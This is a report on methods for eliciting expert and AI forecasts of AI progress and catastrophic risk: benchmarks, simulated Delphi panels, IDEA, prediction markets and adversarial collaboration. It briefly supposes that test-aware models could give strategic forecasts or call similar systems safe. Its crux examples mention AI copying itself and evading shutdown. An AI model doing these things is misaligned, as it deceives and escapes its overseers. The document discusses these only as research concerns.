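Jackson and colleagues discuss AI systems that play the part of experts as another possible source of judgment. These systems are cheap and always available, and their forecasts of near-term events have improved quickly. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on the same questions, and takes each team's median answer on yes-or-no questions. On 99 questions that closed in the first months of 2026, the AI team finished 1.25 points behind, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind.

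The points measure how much probability each side gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that occurred, an AI team 20 points behind would have given it about 57%, and one 1.25 points behind about 69%. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026. AI systems have also gained on humans in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both. In the tournament that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes, humans came first and second and an AI system came third. In the one that ended in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported.

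In the spring comparison, the human professionals did better than the AI team on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won by larger margins when it did win. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system. Combining the AI systems therefore helped a lot, but only up to a point. Teams of two to ten did better than the best system alone, and larger teams did worse as weaker systems joined.

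Whether AI systems now match superforecasters is contested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical extrapolation since then. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and reports that AI systems have not matched its superforecasters in a small sample of client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the matter. It also argues that an AI system that follows market prices can't ignore a market's overreaction to news.

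The strongest criticism of the benchmark is about those market prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it. A system can therefore get a respectable score by staying close to the price. Any market price for a question like whether current approaches will produce AGI by 2030 comes from people guessing about the same distant event, and there is no good evidence on how well AI systems forecast without a price to rely on.

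### Simulated panels

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried to reproduce a whole expert panel with AI by having five copies of a language model each play a different expert in a Delphi exercise. This saves a lot of time, since three rounds with people usually take three or four months.

Lorenz and Fritz checked the panel's accuracy using tests of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates, and asked it to estimate the missing one. With the two most advanced models they tried, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average.

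Other results in the paper cast doubt on forecasting AI progress this way. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the panel's estimates no longer tracked the true values. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which agents were being discussed, and future systems have no name or reputation yet. On one of the tests, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had been shown, and forecasts of AI progress nearly always have to go beyond the best system so far. The panel also understated its uncertainty. Its plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

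The simulated panels agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, two on cyberattacks and one on sea level. The simulated and human panels differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. In one case, the researchers read the models' reasons and found that a question about ransomware was ambiguous. They reworded it, ran the panel again and got consistent estimates. Testing draft questions is probably the best current use for simulated panels. Organisers could test a draft of the scaling question on one in an afternoon and fix the confusing parts before any expert sees it.

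Copies of the same model don't give independent forecasts. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 settled questions. The models answered, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and answered again. Accuracy was measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. When the models came from three different companies and had the same information, discussion reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. Discussion brought no improvement in groups of three copies of one model.

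Adding forecasters to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* forecasts has *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* of the error variance of a single forecast. Averaging ten varied people with a correlation of 0.2 leaves 28% of the variance, while averaging a hundred copies of one model with a correlation of 0.8 leaves 80%. These correlations are invented, but if a hundred copies voted alongside ten people, the result would mostly reflect the opinion of that one model.

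### When AI systems forecast AI

Checking AI forecasters on catastrophic AI risk is harder still, because the AI catastrophes that worry governments haven't happened, so there are no records to test forecasts against. Jackson and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as ForecastBench don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Agreement with human experts is a poor substitute test, because the experts disagree among themselves. Agreement may also arise partly because language models learn from text that includes surveys like ESPAI and the predictions of company leaders, so a model that answers "2047" may only be repeating what it has read. Lorenz and Fritz reduced this problem by using two expert studies published after their models' training data ended.

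AI systems may also be unreliable judges of the dangers of AI systems. Jackson and colleagues worry that as models become more capable and more aware of being tested, their estimates may become biased or even strategic. A dangerous system might have a reason to report that similar systems are safe. The leading AI forecasters have a simpler conflict of interest, since they run on models sold by the companies whose progress they would be forecasting. Organisers could check for favouritism by asking each company's model about its own maker and about rivals, then comparing the answers.

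Officials may also trust an AI forecast less than an equally accurate human one. Jackson and colleagues see this as a matter of legitimacy and suggest combining AI estimates with human oversight. For now, AI forecasts are most useful as a separate set beside the human ones.

### Rules for a mixed panel

Suppose the organisers of the scaling question want a panel of the 80 lab staff and 120 academics from the running example, plus 40 superforecasters. The following rules would deal with most of the problems above.

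Before inviting anyone, the organisers should set quotas for the specific kinds of people they need, because a quota of 80 "industry" experts could fill up with people who have never worked at a leading laboratory. At LEAP's rate of 3.5%, 80 industry panelists would take about 2,300 invitations, and LEAP found only 20 in total at the five companies named earlier. The organisers will probably need the companies' help, but a company that picks its own panelists can pick the ones it likes. They should therefore ask each company for permission and a staff list, and then draw the names at random themselves. A cap on each company's share would stop one employer from dominating the group. They should also publish how many people they invited in each group and how many accepted.

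Everyone on the panel, including academics and superforecasters, should declare their employment, shares, research funding, consulting and strong public positions on AI timelines. Excluding everyone with such interests would remove nearly all the people who have seen unreleased models, so the organisers should keep them and use the declarations to compare the answers of people with different interests. Whoever runs the panel should declare their interests too. The workshop's participants thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it, and an elicitation paid for by one laboratory would have a similar problem.

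The organisers need to know who gave which answer so that they can score the forecasts and check for bias, but employers and the public should not be able to find out. Removing names isn't enough if a table shows the median of the three panelists from one company. Reporting results only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten people, would prevent this. If their employer agrees in writing, the organisers can ask laboratory staff to use everything they know when choosing a number and to leave confidential facts out of their written reasons. For more sensitive reasons, Jackson and colleagues describe tiered disclosure, in which a trusted body sees the details and the public sees a summary. Participants cited NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems as a model, and suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it.

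Finally, the organisers should show the results by group, because the overall figure depends on who accepted. Part A of the scaling question is whether a qualifying system will exist by the end of 2030. With the invented forecasts of 40% and 15% for Part A, the combined average would change as follows.

| Mix of laboratory staff and academics | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 27.5% |
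| 80 and 120, as in the example | 25% |
| 19 to 67, as in the AAAI survey | 20.5% |

Nobody changes their mind in any of these rows. How much weight to give each group in a single figure is a separate decision, and readers can question it only if they can see each group's forecasts. AI systems should have their own column, with the name of each model and the date of each forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows expert, community and AI forecasts of political events side by side, gives the AI systems' reasons, and warns readers that the forecasts have different dates.

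## Letting the experts learn from one another: Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and prediction markets

Organisers can average panel members' separate forecasts or let the members exchange information first. Exchanging information spreads evidence that only some members have and exposes misreadings of the question. It can also lead members to make the same errors, which removes much of the benefit of having a panel.

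In the previous section's invented example, averaging ten people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 left 28% of the error variance of a single forecast. If a discussion raised the correlation to 0.6, 64% would remain, so the discussion would have to cut each person's error variance by more than half for the average to become more accurate. The same trade-off applies to every method below.

### How each method runs

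Delphi dates from the 1950s, and Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) describe it as relatively simple and cheap. A typical exercise goes like this:

1. Each expert answers alone and anonymously, with a number and a short written reason.
2. The organisers send everyone the median, the spread and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, and may change the number or keep it.
4. The organisers repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach a stopping point, then report the median or average of the last round.

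Deciding when to stop is a weakness of Delphi. Many organisers stop at "consensus", which has meant anything from 51% to 80% agreement, according to *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024). The European Food Safety Authority's version fixes the number of rounds beforehand and averages the experts' final answers. The experts don't have to meet, so a Delphi panel can have three members or several hundred.

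The Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) ends with one distribution that the whole group accepts, meaning a full set of probabilities for the possible values of a quantity. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, explains that a group shares information under a facilitator's guidance to reach a consensus, instead of leaving a formula to combine its answers. The steps are:

1. The organisers send out a dossier of evidence and train the experts on a practice question. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, British guidance on forecasting patients' survival, includes both in its example protocol.
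2. Each expert privately gives their own distribution.
3. The facilitator shows the distributions side by side and asks people to explain the differences.
4. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.
5. Software fits a curve to that judgment, and the group checks what it implies.

Imagining an impartial observer lets people agree on a summary without giving up their own views. An expert who still thinks 2032 is the likeliest date can accept a wide distribution around 2040 as a fair summary of the group's views. A SHELF group usually has four to eight members, and the meeting takes about a day for a few quantities. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, who developed the method, say on the SHELF website that an untrained facilitator should be able to run it by following their documents carefully. Soares and colleagues think it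 takes an experienced facilitator to judge the discussion as an impartial observer would. For a group that includes a laboratory executive and a junior academic, an experienced facilitator seems safer.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a form of Delphi in which people discuss their answers, and the organisers do the combining. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used it to forecast conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. They ran everything by conference call and email:

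1. After an opening call, participants had two weeks to research the questions and send in private estimates with ranges.
2. The researchers divided the 76 people who replied into eight random groups, and sent each group a chart of its members' estimates under code names.
3. For ten days, a facilitator collected comments and circulated them daily.
4. Participants had a few more days to send private second estimates, which the researchers averaged.

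The exercise took five weeks, and Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace it. The facilitator doesn't ask the group to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

In a prediction market on the scaling question, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain by buying a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes for less than 40 cents, or by selling one for more. There are no rounds, so traders can act whenever they learn something, and the organisers pay the winners once the answer is known.

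| Method | People | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | From three to hundreds | Often months | Summarising the answers after each round |
| SHELF | About four to eight | About a day, plus preparation | A skilled facilitator, and getting everyone together |
| IDEA | Five to twelve in each group | Five weeks by email, or two days in person | A facilitator |
| Prediction market | Preferably hundreds of traders | Until the question closes | Software, prizes or subsidies, and a judge |

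### Does discussion improve accuracy?

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, ran one of the few experiments that directly compared several methods. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each method, and gave every group the same ten factual questions, such as the percentage of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. In a "nominal group", people estimate privately, talk face to face and then estimate privately again, much as in an IDEA workshop.

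| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi, two rounds | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The order is what supporters of structured methods would expect, but the overall differences could have been due to chance. All three structured methods beat the students' individual first guesses. Only Delphi significantly beat a simple average of each group's first guesses, which requires no discussion.

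The experiment probably understates how much discussion can help experts. The students knew roughly the same things, so they had little to learn from one another, and Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when members hold different information. The experiment also favored ordinary meetings, because the groups had no bosses to defer to. In an earlier review of studies comparing Delphi with unstructured discussion, Delphi was more accurate in five, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

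Both IDEA studies measured the gain between rounds. On the reef, Hemming and colleagues scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is perfect and about 0.3 is the worst possible. In the first round, the typical individual scored 0.042 and the typical group average scored 0.032. In the second round, after discussion, the typical group average scored 0.027. Two-thirds of the improvement came from averaging, and one-third came after the discussion. Averaging did not improve the participants' 80% ranges, which contained the truth only 69% of the time in the first round for both individuals and groups. After the discussion, the groups' ranges contained it 77% of the time.

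In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people to forecast whether 25 published findings in social science would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Five groups of five met for two days and spent about half an hour on each finding. The average Brier score improved by 0.03 after discussion, roughly the gain from raising a forecast from 56% to 60% for an event that then happens. Twenty of the 25 people became more accurate.

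The individual changes were less one-sided. Of the 625 forecasts, 254 improved by an average of 13 percentage points, 121 got worse by an average of 11, and 250 stayed the same. On average, the forecasts moved about 3 points towards the right answer. About a third of the changes made the forecast worse, as in the reef study.

Several researchers worked on both studies, and some of them helped to develop IDEA. Neither study had a control group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's views, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering the question. But part of the gain in the reef study clearly came from exchanging views. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then realised that they had misread the data and changed the figure to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Similar mistakes are likely with the scaling question, because people's answers depend on whether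 they notice that a system must pass in every occupation.

Discussion can't correct an error that everyone shares. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecast whether five findings from preclinical cancer research would hold up in repeat experiments. The experts predicted success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the findings held up.

### Markets against intelligence reports

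The best-known evidence that prediction markets forecast more accurately than written expert analysis comes from Stastny and Lehner (2018), *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by US intelligence analysts and posted them as questions on a market inside the intelligence agencies. The market had thousands of members, including several hundred regular traders, and used points instead of money. The reports stated likelihoods in words, so five other experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability each forecast implied.

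The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, and those from the reports by 0.416. Later news doesn't seem to explain the market's lead, even though the researchers posted the questions weeks or months after the reports came out. The lead was largest on questions posted within 35 days of the reports (0.170) and almost vanished on those posted after more than 50 (0.017). Asking the readers to allow for recent events only cut the reports' error to 0.394.

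The reports did worse partly because their language was vague. When two or more people read the same forecast, their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points in about a quarter of cases. The readers' own guesses before opening a report also scored better (0.371) than the probabilities they took from it.

The market's record was still poor. Only four of the 15 events it gave a 60% to 80% chance happened. Overall, only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 0% every time would have given an average error of about 0.18 and beaten both sides. But nobody could have known beforehand that so few would happen, and the plain difference between forecast and outcome rewards extreme answers. The market also had the better Brier score.

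The comparison doesn't show that trading made the difference. Hundreds of people contributed to the market, while each forecast based on a report came from one to four readers. A simple poll of the same traders might have done as well. Wintle and colleagues list four earlier projects in which researchers both ran a market and polled people on whether findings would replicate. The markets called more outcomes correctly in two projects (71% against 58%, and 75% against 67%) and tied with the polls in the other two (86% and 61%). The polls did worse partly because averaging makes forecasts too cautious, which organisers can correct with arithmetic.

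Prediction markets seem to have no advantage over Delphi. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment in which the two did equally well on long-term forecasting problems. Market prices also omit the reasoning that the intelligence reports included. In 32 of the 37 cases where readers moved their own forecasts in the opposite direction from a report's conclusion, they became more accurate. They had apparently learned something from the analysis that its writers had missed. An official deciding how to prepare for AGI needs that kind of analysis as well as a price.

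### What organisers have tried on AI

Researchers increasingly use Delphi to forecast how AI will develop in one field, such as healthcare or education, but few if any have used it for questions about governing AI. Sarma and colleagues want organisers to find out whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, and a Delphi exercise that stops at consensus can hide the source of disagreement. Delphi studies are also hard to score because they typically end in qualitative conclusions instead of numerical predictions. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) makes this point and proposes replacing the experts with language models.

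Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026) ran a Delphi study for the British government on how AI will change the skills people need. They worked on it from November 2023 to March 2025, and the government published it in January 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. A panel on AI that takes more than a year may be describing systems that people no longer use.

Other panels try to turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues in which researchers divide a danger, such as a cyberattack, into a series of steps. They show experts a model's score on a relevant benchmark and ask how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of completing each step. A computer then combines the answers, with their uncertainty, into an estimate of yearly damage. Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks using two benchmarks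 of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. They also asked experts how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage they do.

Small errors compound quickly in such a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps and an attacker without AI has a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of completing them. The whole attack then succeeds 6% of the time. If the experts think a model adds 10 percentage points to each step, the chance of success becomes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%, so AI appears to double it. If the true gain is only 5 points a step, the chance is about 8.7%. Discussion could help by revealing what each expert assumes about the attacker, but experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data.

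No published study appears to have compared these methods by giving the same AI capability questions to comparable groups of experts. LEAP collects separate answers and the XPT used team debates, but their participants and questions differed, so their results can't show which format works better. In healthcare, Soares and colleagues found little or nothing to support one method over another.

LEAP's organisers could run the missing experiment. Their 339 experts are enough for 11 groups of ten in each of three formats: answering twice alone, Delphi and IDEA. Every group would forecast the same 25 or more events due within a year, since Brier scores are unstable with fewer than about 20 questions per person. Graefe and Armstrong also had 11 groups for each method but could not tell the methods apart with ten questions, so more questions would help. Even then, the experiment might not detect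 a difference as small as the one Wintle and colleagues found.

### How the methods go wrong

A panel can agree without learning anything. Suppose five experts give Part A of the scaling question chances of 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 50%. After a discussion they give 15%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The average barely changes, from 24% to about 22%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 45 points to 15. An official who saw only the second set would think the experts nearly agreed. Organisers can suspect false consensus when answers converge but the experts give no new reasons for changing them, or when the same panel's answers to short-range questions converge without becoming more accurate.

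SHELF and consensus-seeking forms of Delphi are most exposed to this risk, and Soares and colleagues warn that their final distributions may be artificially narrow. For example, half of a group might expect AGI in about 2031 and the other half in about 2050. If they settle on 2040, give or take three years, their forecast will be one that nobody held at the start. In the reef study, where the facilitator didn't seek agreement, people mostly kept their first answers. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates, and their ranges stayed about as wide.

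In an open meeting, senior people can pull everyone towards their own view. Organisers can detect this by checking whether second-round answers keep moving towards one person's first answer, including on questions where that person was wrong. On the reef, neither experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, which weakens the case for deferring to senior people. Participants there nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men who took part were more overconfident. Their 80% ranges contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women. Anonymous answers protect against the influence of status only if the discussion is anonymous too, because in a field this small, participants on a video call will recognise the head of a laboratory.

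People also leave between rounds. Of the 76 people who answered the first round of the reef study, 18 withdrew, mostly because they were too busy. Their first answers had been as accurate as everyone else's, so their leaving did little harm. On an AI panel, the people who leave may hold different views from those who stay. In the running example, the 80 laboratory staff and 120 academics have an average forecast of 25%. If 32 of the laboratory staff and 12 of the academics drop out, the average falls to about 23% even if nobody changes their mind. The organisers should therefore compare the first answers of those who left and those who stayed, and report the change in the average separately for people who answered both times.

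A market needs enough traders, or its price hardly moves for weeks and then jumps because of a single order. Software called a market maker partly solves this problem by always offering to trade. Under a common rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, raising the price from *p* to *q* costs a trader *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), where the organisers choose *b*. If *b* is $100, a trader can raise the price from 20% to 40% for $100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about $29. If *b* is $10,000, the same change costs about $2,900, but the organisers could lose up to about $6,900 on a contract that opens at 50%.

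Long waits make the problem worse. Suppose a trader thinks a contract due in four years has a 40% chance of paying $1, and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Buying makes sense only below 33 cents, because 40 cents in four years is worth 33 cents now. Betting against the event makes sense only above about 51 cents. Between those prices the trader stays out, so the market can show any probability from 33% to 51% without the trader correcting it.

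Markets also reward people for trading on secrets. A laboratory researcher who sees an unreleased model pass Part A's tests while the contract costs 20 cents can make 80 cents on each one. These trades would improve the forecast, but they would also reveal the laboratory's progress to rivals and probably break the researcher's employment contract. Outsiders who expect to lose to insiders will stop trading, which thins the market further. The typical sign of insider trading is a sudden price rise with no public news, followed weeks later by an announcement. The intelligence agencies could limit the danger by keeping their market closed and using points instead of money. Rival AI companies have much less reason to trust one another, and banning their staff from trading would remove the traders who know most.

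### A format for laboratory staff and academics

For the scaling question, IDEA with a written, anonymous discussion is the best choice on present evidence. The previous section's panel of 240 people would divide into 24 groups of ten, each with five academics, three or four people from laboratories and one or two superforecasters. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the reef exercise, seven or eight would remain in each group. That should be enough, since a combined group of all 58 people who finished that exercise did no better than the average small group.

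1. **Briefing.** Everyone gets the same definitions and evidence, and can ask what the question means.
2. **First forecast.** Each person privately gives a probability and a reason within two weeks. The organisers keep these answers unchanged.
3. **Discussion.** For ten days, members write to their group under code names. The facilitator first asks the people with the highest and lowest forecasts to explain themselves, then asks everyone for the best argument against their own view.
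4. **Second forecast.** Each person privately answers again and says in a sentence what changed their mind, if anything did.
5. **Report.** The organisers combine the answers and publish both rounds, with laboratory staff and academics shown separately.

Writing is especially useful for laboratory staff because, unlike in a workshop, they can check a message against their confidentiality rules before sending it. In conversation they might reveal something confidential or say nothing at all. Code names also make an academic less likely to defer to a famous engineer, and an employee less likely to worry about contradicting their boss. Writing style and detail may still reveal who wrote a message, so the organisers should put colleagues from the same company in different groups where they can.

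The format has drawbacks. Students in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment preferred talking in person, and busy experts may find a written exchange dull and drop out. One facilitator handled all eight groups in the reef study, so 24 groups would need about three facilitators. If each panelist spent four hours and earned the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid, the fees would total $96,000.

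SHELF would suit a narrower job, such as estimating a single step in a model of cyberattacks, where the model's users need one distribution. On the scaling question, it would merge the laboratory and academic views, which officials need to see separately. A market that uses points could run alongside the panel for questions that close within months, but laboratory staff should not trade on questions about their own company's products.

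The organisers should choose six of the 24 groups at random to serve as controls on a set of short-range questions. Members of these groups would answer the questions twice without seeing one another's forecasts, then join the discussion of the scaling question. If the control groups improved as much as the others, the organisers could drop the discussion next time and spend the money on recruiting more people from the laboratories.

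## Finding out what the experts disagree about

After a good discussion, the laboratory staff may still put Part A of the scaling question at 40% and the academics at 15%. An official then needs to know why they differ. If the groups expect different test results over the next two years, the official can wait and see who was right. If they expect the same results but would draw different conclusions from them, waiting won't help much.

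Experts can find out what they disagree about through adversarial collaboration, a term that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, often under a neutral umpire, and both agree beforehand which results would move them towards the other's position. Psychologists can then run the experiment, but people who disagree about AI in 2050 can't, so they look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts, that will be settled within a few years.

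### Two months of argument about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI in April and May 2023, after the XPT, in which specialists and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of the study, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) is the version published in *Risk Analysis*.

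The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%.

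The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each, and later ran four more that took about an hour each.

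| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The two groups barely converged, and the debate probably caused little of the change. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out a few weeks before the project began.

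Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's list for the other side mostly matched the other side's own. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

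This omission may matter a lot. The sceptics tended to list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities. With five steps at 25% each, the chance of extinction is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants tended to list the things that survival requires. With five of those at 95% each, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over which list to start from.

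### What carries over to forecasts of capability

The study was about catastrophe, but its two groups agreed about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, or powerful systems that nobody deploys widely. Organisers who ask only whether a capability will exist by a distant date could therefore miss a disagreement of centuries about when its effects will arrive.

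The procedure, including the summaries, paired calls and search for cruxes, should work for capability questions, but the lack of convergence may not carry over. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because that possibility alone would put their expected future forecast above 0.1%. An academic who gives Part A 15% has much more room to update. Evidence from 2028 should also be more informative about 2030 than about 2100.

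### Objections to the choice of people

Critics of the XPT had offered two explanations for why its participants did not agree. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. Peter McCluskey, a participant, said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

The 2023 study was partly a reply to them. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation, recommended or approved the concerned specialists. The sceptics read essays on AI risk that the foundation's staff had suggested, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Rosenberg and colleagues call the result "moderate" evidence in the body of their report, and "strong" evidence in its conclusion, that poor engagement and weak experts did not cause the disagreement. "Moderate" seems right because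 the study had only 22 participants.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and many of the concerned participants came through its contacts or through the effective altruism movement. The study may therefore not show how other AI researchers would argue with superforecasters. The organisers also chose people for their extreme forecasts, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure disagreement across the whole field.

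Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about the concerned group's long arguments. One thought the length natural, because predicting something unprecedented takes a longer argument than pointing out that it has never happened. Another accepted this explanation but replied that a long argument that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. The superforecasters' record doesn't settle this, because it comes mostly from questions that closed within about two years.

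### What a crux is worth

The value of a crux is the amount by which an expert expects their main forecast to change once they know the crux's answer. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast would rise to 28% if that happened, and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The expected change is

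0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points.

Alice shouldn't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should change it now. Organisers can use this to check people's answers. A person's forecasts for each outcome, weighted by how likely they think that outcome is, should add up to their current forecast. For Alice, 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%, which matches her current forecast.

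A dramatic event can be a poor crux if forecasters think it unlikely. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the expected change was about 0.006 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are useful for deciding what to watch for, but a forecaster will probably learn little from waiting for them.

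The researchers' own measure uses logarithms, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. They compare each crux with a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's crux gives her about 2% as much information as the crystal ball. For the median person in each group, the best question on the list gave 5% to 10% as much.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates, a question that made no difference to the median sceptic. Participants probably assumed that people whose judgment they trusted would have a good reason for changing their minds,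 rather than planning simply to copy them.

### Cruxes that narrow a gap and cruxes that widen it

A crux that would change both people's minds may still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how far apart each sceptic and each concerned participant would be after learning the answer. The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

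For the median pair, the expected gap would shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned member's forecast would rise much more than the sceptic's. If METR found nothing, the gap would narrow to about 19 points, because the concerned member's forecast would fall.

Learning the answer to the question about the safety researchers would probably widen the disagreement. The median pair for that question was 30 points apart and could expect to end up about 33 points apart. The sceptic would keep the same forecast whatever the answer, while the concerned member would raise theirs if the researchers did not change their minds, which both thought more likely.

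These numbers depend on people knowing how they would react to events they have never seen, and there is little evidence that they do. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two separate events, their median forecast of catastrophe given those events was 37%. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, it was 17%, so what had raised their forecast of catastrophe now lowered it. Some participants also changed their forecasts in response to new AI policy during the project, although the group had mostly said that policy questions would matter little to them.

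People may also seem to disagree about what an event means because they are imagining different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that only technically qualifies. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one of the report's criteria was much harder to meet than the others, since by human standards it would take a team of engineers.

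On Part A of the scaling question, a good crux could do much better than 5%. Suppose the organisers ask whether AI will reliably complete week-long software projects by the end of 2028. All numbers below are invented.

| | Laboratory group | Academic group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A now | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Chance that AI completes such projects by 2028 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Part A if it does | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
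| Part A if it doesn't | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10 points |

The gap between the groups falls from 25 points to 10 whether or not the software result occurs. The groups mostly agree on what that result would mean, but disagree about how likely it is. An official could see from this table that the end of 2028 is a good time to ask the experts again.

### Conditional trees

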